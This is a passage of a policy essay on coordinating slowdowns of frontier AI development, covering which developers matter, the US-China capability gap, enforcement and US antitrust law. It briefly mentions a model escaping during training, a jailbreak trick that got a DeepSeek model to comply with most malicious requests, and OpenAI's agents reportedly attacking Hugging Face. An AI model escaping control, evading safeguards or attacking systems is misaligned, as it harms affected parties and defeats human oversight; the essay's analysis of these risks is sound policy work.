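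None of these deadlines requires a developer to delay a model, so the accord is self-regulation but not collective restraint. Its signatories include all five developers that various rankings place at or near the frontier. SpaceX's signature also brings in xAI, the main American developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. Its head, Jensen Huang, signed two weeks after calling predictions of catastrophe irresponsible, which suggests that the accord demanded little.

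The pattern resembles Barrett's result, with fewer developers joining the arrangements that demand more. The accord has the widest membership among the leading developers, and its measures are mostly ones they could take without falling behind. Three companies are planning a body that might hold up a release. Only Anthropic has announced a delay in training its next model to meet a higher safety standard. The pattern could have other explanations, such as presidential pressure on companies to sign the accord, and three arrangements are too few to test a theory.

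Later the same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of another joint pledge, ten principles for responsible development drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Because these lists overlap, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI deal with each other regularly, which should make a stricter agreement easier. But the overlap does not bring in the developers that would benefit most from staying outside such an agreement.

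### Whose absence would matter most

If the aim is to prevent loss of control, the absence of a leading company would do the most damage. Leading companies have the most capable systems before anyone else can use them, and a dangerous one could escape during training or internal testing. A leader that kept training would expose everyone to this risk, however careful the others were, and would give its rivals a reason to resume training. The planned Standards Authority includes the three companies most often named as leaders, but it would reportedly focus on tests before release, which may come too late to prevent an escape.

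A pause of a year or more could hold without a small follower that depends on distilling the leaders' models, but it would be much less likely to hold without a well-funded company close behind them. That company has its own computing power and researchers, so it could pass the level at which the leaders stopped. Its absence matters much less for a six-week pause, unless it is already within six weeks of the lead.

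If the aim is to keep a capability from criminals, the developer whose absence matters most is one that publishes the weights of a model with that capability. A company that sells access can block a suspicious customer or withdraw a model, but published weights cannot be recalled, and users can remove many of the safeguards. The publisher's absence starts to matter only when its models reach the capability the leaders are withholding. Because open-weight models trail the leaders by six to seven months in cyber capability, the leaders could withhold a hacking tool for three months even if no publisher of open weights had agreed to wait.

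Meta fits more than one of these descriptions. One ranking in September 2026 placed it third among AI laboratories, it can pay for enormous computing power, and it became known in AI for its open-weight models. It has signed the White House accord, but it is not helping to plan the Standards Authority, and Zuckerberg does not think the industry needs a coordinated slowdown. Of the American companies outside the Authority, Meta is probably the one whose absence would do the most harm. Recruiting it would still leave out the Chinese developers that publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and no American arrangement includes them.

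## Concentration in the United States, in China and across both

The absence of Chinese developers matters more the longer the others intend to wait. The leading American developers could wait three months without them, but a one-year agreement might need several Chinese companies, whose government regards the United States as a rival.

Measured by revenue, the industry remains concentrated when American and Chinese developers are counted together. Adding China's six leading AI companies to the two American leaders lowers the HHI only from about 5,330 to 4,420, assuming the six are equal in size and together earn a tenth of the leaders' combined revenue. But an agreement would then need eight signatures instead of two. With five American and seven Chinese developers, 35 of the 66 possible pairs would include one firm from each country.

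If each government could bind its own developers, an agreement would need only two parties. Whether they could depends partly on how much control Beijing has over its AI companies.

### The Chinese developers

China's AI developers include large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. They are small by American standards. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

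Chinese AI developers are mainly short of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese chip makers' share of their home AI chip market rose from under 10 percent before the 2022 export controls to nearly 50 percent, according to Harvard Kennedy School. But 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they rent most of them in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia and Singapore.

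The chip shortage also helps explain why Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can let others run its model, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* pointed out in 2025. Publishing the weights makes a model popular but hard to charge for. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models private, although Moonshot announced two months later that its largest model, Kimi K3, would be open-weight.

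The Chinese state has several ways to influence these companies. Several ministries have shaped AI policy since a national development plan in 2017 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect Chinese chip makers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. Beijing can therefore press its companies to give up something they want, but they may look for a substitute.

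It is unclear whether Beijing would use this power to hold back a dangerous model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether the government would license, lock down or freely allow a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In June a co-founder of Zhipu predicted that China would have such a model by the end of the year.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese companies have signed at least two sets of joint safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined 15 companies from other countries, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, in promising to publish the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. MiniMax and 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the original signatories.

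In China, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments in December 2024 that were drawn up by a national industry alliance with government backing. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research. These promises resemble those of American developers and, like them, are voluntary. They make the companies' conduct more alike but do not commit any company to waiting for a rival.

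Chinese developers have published little evidence that they test their models for safety. Anthropic, which competes with these developers, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Laboratories may run tests that they do not publish, but other developers cannot rely on results they have not seen.

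### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. No American model was better until OpenAI's o3 reached 146.8 on 16 April 2025, so on 16 December Qwen3-Max was eight months behind. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as equal to o3 and its measured lag would have been shorter.

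The longest gap, 14 months, was the one that ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. It was that long partly because GPT-4 stayed in first place for an unusually long time.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the leading American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026). A small difference in score can still represent several months of work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated the gap for Kimi K3 using two indexes, comparing the model on each with the nearest American models and with the long-term trend.

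| Index | Gap to the nearest American models | Gap between the trends |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Chinese developers' models do well. The ECI accounts for how hard each test is. scaling01 therefore treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better guide to general capability.

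All of these gaps measure how long ago American developers released a model as good as today's best Chinese one. The time a pause could gain depends on how long followers will take to match the leaders' current models. By extending the Chinese trend on the ECI, scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its release, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos and assumes that a trend based on a few models will continue, but it suggests that a pause could gain more time than the seven-month average implies.

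Dating models by their public release can also understate the American lead. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch in April, whereas ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out. In a forum exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one side argued that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out only two months after a comparable Claude model. The other replied that the real gap was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos by then. If Chinese laboratories also began to keep their best models private, release dates would understate their progress too.

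The blogger gleech adds that Chinese models may do worse than American ones on unfamiliar tasks.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models may have widened in late 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. It suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. Part of the change came from new tests in the index, on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

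### What would happen if American developers slowed down

In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would be less likely than many people fear to keep their present speed and take the lead, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. It starts from a gap of six to seven months and expects that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones. It then considers two kinds of slowdown.

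In the first, American developers limit the inputs to their research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate it. Each further step in capability requires several times more computing power, so a developer that gives up half of its chips loses much less than half of its lead. The Institute for Progress estimate, for example, associates a 16-fold advantage in computing power with a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months.

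| Computing power that American developers keep | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if following recovers 6.5 months | Lead if following recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

The last column is probably more realistic for deep cuts, because a follower has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that this kind of slowdown would reduce the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. The table supports that conclusion for a single halving, but a fixed cap would shrink the lead further every year if Chinese computing power kept growing.

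As with a complete freeze, followers that depend on the leaders would take longer to pass them than to match them. If American developers slowed to half their usual pace and Chinese developers, starting seven months behind, kept their present speed, the Chinese developers would catch up after 14 months. If they needed their own computing power to go further, they would in effect start 13 months behind and overtake after 26 months.

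In the second scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before release. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap because delaying releases by another six months would remove roughly six months of new material for followers to learn from, about as much progress as they are assumed to gain by following.

The gap that the public sees could still shrink. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead internally and currently release models two months after they are ready. Delaying release by another six months would make their public models eight months old, so Chinese models would at first seem only one month behind. If Chinese progress then slowed until it depended only on Chinese computing power, the real lead would grow to 13 months and the visible lead would recover to five. Meanwhile, politicians who saw that Chinese models had almost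 caught up might demand an end to the delay.

The weakest step in both scenarios is the estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following, because there is little evidence for it. Longer delays would give spies more time to steal an unreleased model. Chinese developers might respond by spending more on original research, and the Chinese government could pool their chips. Delaying only releases would do little to prevent a model from escaping.

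Some evidence from November 2026 suggests that Chinese developers depend on access to American technology. Zhipu missed the planned date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. On 19 November, a US rule began restricting large-scale rental of advanced American chips to Chinese companies abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all such access.

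In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that safeguards against distillation slow the refinement of existing models, while curbs on computing power delay the large training runs that flagship models need. Because the two measures affect different stages of training, it is hard to tell how much distillation alone matters. Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November, and Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture rather than distillation. The American frontier also kept advancing throughout, so the episode does not show what Chinese developers would do if that progress stopped.

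### Whether every month of lead counts

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". On this view, losing even a little of that lead is dangerous, because a few months could decide which country first gains a military advantage from a new capability. In clips on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country could not lose "the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it wanted to keep its lead.

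80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which might help China catch up. This makes his position inconsistent but does not refute the argument. A one-month lead could matter a great deal if AI soon speeds up AI research, because the leader could then pull further ahead. But in that case a hasty mistake could also be harder to correct.

Supporters of restraint disagree over what to do about China. Some think American developers can hold back without an agreement while they are ahead. ChinaTalk says its analysis strengthens that case, and mtslive's *America First* argues that slowing American models would probably slow open models from other countries too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would affect the race by only 1 or 2 percent.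 If that means 2 percent of American computing power, the United States would lose about three days of its lead, by the arithmetic above. However, those demands are much milder than a pause, and the case for acting alone weakens as the lead runs out.

Others want democracies to agree first and then negotiate with China from a position of strength. Amodei's three steps follow this order. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, so they should widen that lead with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. Anthropic thinks such policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that a close race would discourage companies and governments from taking precautions, and that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

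Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When people in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, she asked how far and got no clear answer. She thinks people still fear China despite evidence of an American lead because they point to other Chinese strengths, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this cannot make up for the advanced chips it lacks. If she is right, developers that wait for a safe lead may never slow down. A government could reduce this danger by stating in advance how large a lead it would need to accept a slowdown.

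A third group thinks that an agreement without China is worthless. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump also opposes slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The campaign group Pause AI shares the premise but supports a pause, mainly an international one under a treaty that China also signs. The claim seems too strong for a short delay, which could reduce the risk of an accident at a leading American laboratory whatever China did. It is more plausible for a pause of several years.

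Chinese commentators object that an agreement without China is a way to contain it. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times, argued that both sides of the American debate wanted to preserve US dominance. It quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Amodei's call for tighter chip controls gives the charge some basis, since those controls would slow Chinese developers whether or not American ones waited. But Anthropic later announced that it had delayed training its next model, which is evidence against Ma's claim.

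### The talks between the two governments

Chinese officials have been more conciliatory than the commentators. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued such talks would help Washington learn about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one.

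Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another dialogue by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The lack of detail matters more than the disagreement over the name. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an incident and who would answer at each end. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, the channel could help Washington explain that it was not a deliberate attack, but it would not prevent the accident.

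Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency reported that Xi called for the two countries to cooperate in keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

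Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. That could lead to common standards, but neither government has proposed a joint limit on AI development. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Enforcement across the divide

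American developers could enforce a strict agreement among themselves with contracts, auditors and, if Congress acted, federal law. But no court or regulator has authority over developers in both the United States and China, and the Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members. Nuclear operators obeyed their inspectors partly because they shared an insurer, but American and Chinese AI developers have no common supplier that could put similar pressure on them without its government's approval. Embedded evaluators would also be harder to arrange across the two countries than within one, since each government might regard the other's inspectors as spies.

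Treating each country as a single party would make an agreement simpler. On the earlier calculation, two equal parties can sustain cooperation only if each thinks cheating would give it less than a 50% chance of winning permanently. Officials who describe AI as an arms race may estimate that chance to be higher than a company would. They may also suspect the other side is training a model in secret, and a military project would be harder to inspect than a commercial one.

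The United States has a powerful sanction in its control over advanced chips, but does not use it to reward restraint. Under the current rules, a Chinese developer that paused would face the same restrictions as one that raced ahead. The Commerce Department reviews, case by case, requests to keep renting computing power to Chinese companies, so it could in principle favour developers that accept inspections. That would give them a reason to cooperate, but it would also supply a rival with the chips Washington most wants to withhold. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

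## When safety coordination among a few firms becomes a cartel

Firms that can agree to hold back a dangerous product can also agree to hold back a useful one. The repeated-game condition described earlier, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, is the same for a price-fixing cartel as for developers delaying a risky model, because it does not depend on whether the public benefits. American authorities have acted against cooperation that had a public purpose. They encouraged carmakers to work together on exhaust emissions, then sued them for doing so, and their suit over the Television Code's advertising limits ended the code.

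### How courts sort agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists. Price-fixing, bid-rigging, dividing up a market and limiting output are the standard examples, and defendants can't excuse them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms and considering the defendants' market share and their reasons for the agreement.

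Safety arguments may carry little weight under either method. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

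AI developers could try to distinguish their case from the engineers'. The engineers banned all competitive bids, whether or not a low bid put anyone in danger, while a pause could begin only after a model had failed a test for a specific danger. Felstead thinks a court might treat such a pause more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. But a company's lawyers may not want to risk years of litigation over the question.

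### A joint standard and a joint limit

Suppose four developers with 90 percent of sales agree not to release a model until an independent laboratory has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. The test takes two weeks and costs $2 million, and the laboratory publishes the result. Each developer still decides what to train, when to submit it and what to charge, and may do more testing.

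A court would probably judge this standard under the rule of reason. The harms are a short delay and a cost that might keep out a small rival. The developers could argue that the test helps competition because it lets customers compare models on a risk they cannot measure themselves. A plaintiff might still win by showing that a cheaper test would work as well, or that the four developers designed theirs so that a rival's open-weight model would fail.

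Suppose the same four firms agree that none of them will train a model with more than 10^27 operations for a year. They do no joint research and offer customers nothing new, so the agreement only limits what each would otherwise develop. A judge could treat it as illegal per se. If the agreement delayed a better model by six months, and the improvement was worth $2 a month to each of 10 million subscribers, they would lose $120 million. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, which here would be $360 million.

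The law firm Holland & Knight says a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. That is sensible legal advice, but joint research alone does not remove the pressure to race.

A safety standard can also act as a limit on development. Under one form of pacing, a model that can break into software at a certain rate would have to meet an alignment standard before its developer continues. This would delay developers by a few weeks if they know how to meet the standard, but would stop all of them indefinitely if nobody does. In that case, a court might judge the standard by its effect rather than its name.

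An agreement is easier to defend under the rule of reason if its members have a small share of the market, but a pause that leaves out most frontier developers does little to reduce the danger.

### What counts as an agreement

A developer that slows down alone does not break Section 1, because it has made no agreement with a rival. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) explains that companies may even match each other's prices without breaking Section 1, if they do so by watching each other rather than by agreeing.

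Silent coordination is harder in larger groups. In the laboratory markets described earlier, pairs kept prices well above cost without talking, but groups of four did not. Two AI developers might therefore manage to slow down lawfully by watching each other, while five probably could not. Even two would struggle, because a rival's training runs are much harder to see than its prices.

Developers that share an evaluator have not necessarily made an agreement with each other. In Gibson v. Cendyn, plaintiffs objected that competing hotels used the same pricing software. Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing* reports that the hotels had not pooled confidential information or promised to follow the software's recommendations, and that a federal appeals court rejected the claim in August 2025. By similar reasoning, two developers would not have conspired merely because both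 use METR, an AI evaluation institute. It would be different if each had promised the other to stop whenever METR told it to.

Felstead applies this distinction to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but high if they sign a formal agreement. If each has a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, though one developer's failed test still delays another's product.

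The terms that would make a pause effective, such as notices, inspections and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A vaguer understanding would be legally safer but easier to break.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between laboratories. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei did not think the government had to take part in the conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. According to Business Today, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver.

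OpenAI and Anthropic may have meant different kinds of cooperation. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as covering talks about joint limits on the pace of development. Altman had promised to admit outside evaluators, which a company can do without its rivals. OpenAI could therefore be right that evaluators and common tests need no waiver, even if Anthropic is right that a joint limit needs one.

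The request had little political support. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" but also proposed a way to structure safety talks. A public request is unlikely to be cover for a conspiracy, but it can still serve a company's commercial interests, so the terms of any waiver matter more than the motive for asking.

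### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay the day he published it, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they trace the coordination to the July letter in which employees of AI companies described the pressure not to slow down alone.

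The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

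The claim is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Their public statements set no speed, date or penalty, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Anthropic later delayed a training run and OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but each gave its own safety reasons. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the companies' private talks produced something more definite, and they might obtain records of those talks if the case continues.

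SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, a judge had refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

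Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued for nearly the opposite reason. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that they asked a California state court to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. If the nonprofits won, the companies would all have to slow down without having agreed to.

### Sacks's charge of a duopoly

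David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post on 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", because their companies have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence". He told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also thought they had selfish reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous liability and because customers prefer predictable models.

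Sacks is right that no waiver is necessary if each company has enough reason to slow down on its own. But in the same post he suggested that the two companies could "agree not to build" superintelligence, and such an agreement would fall under Section 1. A federal official's approval would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and customers did sue five days after his post.

Sacks's count of two developers fits the revenue figures better than the capability rankings, so a close rival might pass Anthropic and OpenAI during a long pause. His description also weakens his reassurance about antitrust, because an agreement between two companies that dominate a market harms competition more than one between two companies in a crowded market.

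### What the antitrust experts advised

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needs special legal protection. Most opposed an exemption from Congress but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help.

Some experts thought existing law was enough. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under the current rules, but accepted that fear of lawsuits might discourage useful cooperation. There is some evidence of this fear. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety in 2025, they used only publicly released models, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased ones. The companies also had trade secrets to protect, so clearer law might not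 have changed what they shared.

Another expert preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. This would avoid relying on rivals to police each other. But it does not settle what developers may do together before a law passes, when the danger could grow fastest.

One supporter of guidance objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because the engineers' case may forbid it and antitrust officials are not experts on AI safety. If officials accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, other industries would offer social goals of their own. This is a serious objection to a joint limit, but a weaker one to a common test that gives customers better information. Guidance on these terms would therefore protect standards and leave the legal status of pacing mostly unchanged.

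At least one respondent would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing "a slippery slope" without one. But an exemption also carries a risk. Another respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Critics on the American right argue that safety rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls audits a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. If an audit cost $10 million a year, it would take about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, but half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million a year. The article also mentions the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

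Exempting small companies from audits would address much of the objection to their cost. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defended simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. If an audit law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold for most duties under California's law, a $10 million audit would cost a covered company at most 2 percent of its revenue. But a small developer with a dangerous model would also be exempt.

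Townhall would rely on product liability instead, because liability grows with the harm a product does and does not burden a harmless start-up. This works well for ordinary harms but less well for a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it has. A developer worth $1.5 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for less than a third of it, and a start-up could pay for almost none.

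The American Conservative suggests a financial motive for pacing. Developers spend heavily to keep up with each other, and pacing would let them cut that spending without a more aggressive competitor overtaking them. A cartel against innovation would work this way. But the savings would be limited at first because developers must still pay for the computing capacity they have already ordered.

A voluntary pause does little to keep out newcomers, because outsiders can keep working and catch up while the members wait. Incumbents gain protection mainly from measures that also bind outsiders, such as compulsory approval. Amodei wants a law as well as voluntary cooperation. A voluntary pause could still benefit incumbents if the firms behind them depend on learning from them, since those firms would slow down too.

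The same magazine compares embedded evaluators with the published prices that helped railway cartels catch members giving secret discounts. Inspection can help enforce a harmful agreement as well as a useful one. An evaluator would be less useful to a cartel if it reported only safety breaches and did not share a developer's prices and release plans with the others.

Compulsory approval may hurt Meta's open models most, according to Townhall. Open models can also help defenders. The American Conservative reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the platform used the open-weight model GLM to analyse the attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked such work. Rules that removed open models could leave defenders dependent on a few companies. But the lack of safeguards that helped Hugging Face would also help an attacker, and a developer could give verified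 defenders a less restricted model without publishing its weights.

### Four remedies

The proposed remedies differ in who must act and in whether they protect a joint limit or only a joint standard.

| Remedy | Who must act | What it could protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | A specific plan, more likely a standard than a limit | Customers and states can still sue |
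| Statutory safe harbour | Congress | Whatever Congress defines, possibly including a limit | It could shelter ordinary collusion |
| Supervised self-regulatory body | Congress, if membership is compulsory | Rules that a government agency approves | Existing members may shape the rules to suit themselves |
| Regulation | Congress or the states | Slowing down without any agreement | It takes time to pass, and companies may capture it |

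A business review letter is the quickest of these. Companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could request a letter for the tests that their planned Standards Authority would use. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened an inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors. The Mercatus Center argued in a comment to the two agencies that safety testing and common standards should normally be judged under the rule of reason, with safe harbours where appropriate.

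The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already provides a partial safe harbour. It puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. The Act would help developers that study safety together, but it was not designed for developers that agree to do less research. A new law could cover pauses that begin after a failed test, end by a fixed date and involve no discussion of prices. It would also need to let companies release fixes, which the carmakers' pact allowed them to hold back. A narrower law would be less useful to a cartel but might become outdated sooner.

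A supervised body modelled on FINRA would offer more protection than the planned Standards Authority, because a government agency would approve its rules. Sacks objects that such a body is not really self-regulation. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. His concern about queues is reasonable. If developers submitted 12 models a month and the body could test ten, 24 models would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait more than two months. Fees from developers could pay for more testers, and an automatic deadline could prevent long waits, though it might also let a model through before testing was finished.

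Regulation removes the antitrust problem most completely, because companies that obey a legal limit have not agreed among themselves to set one. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Felstead considered action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Democrats have since won control of Congress and want to regulate AI, which makes legislation more likely, although Trump could veto a bill.

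### Keeping the market open

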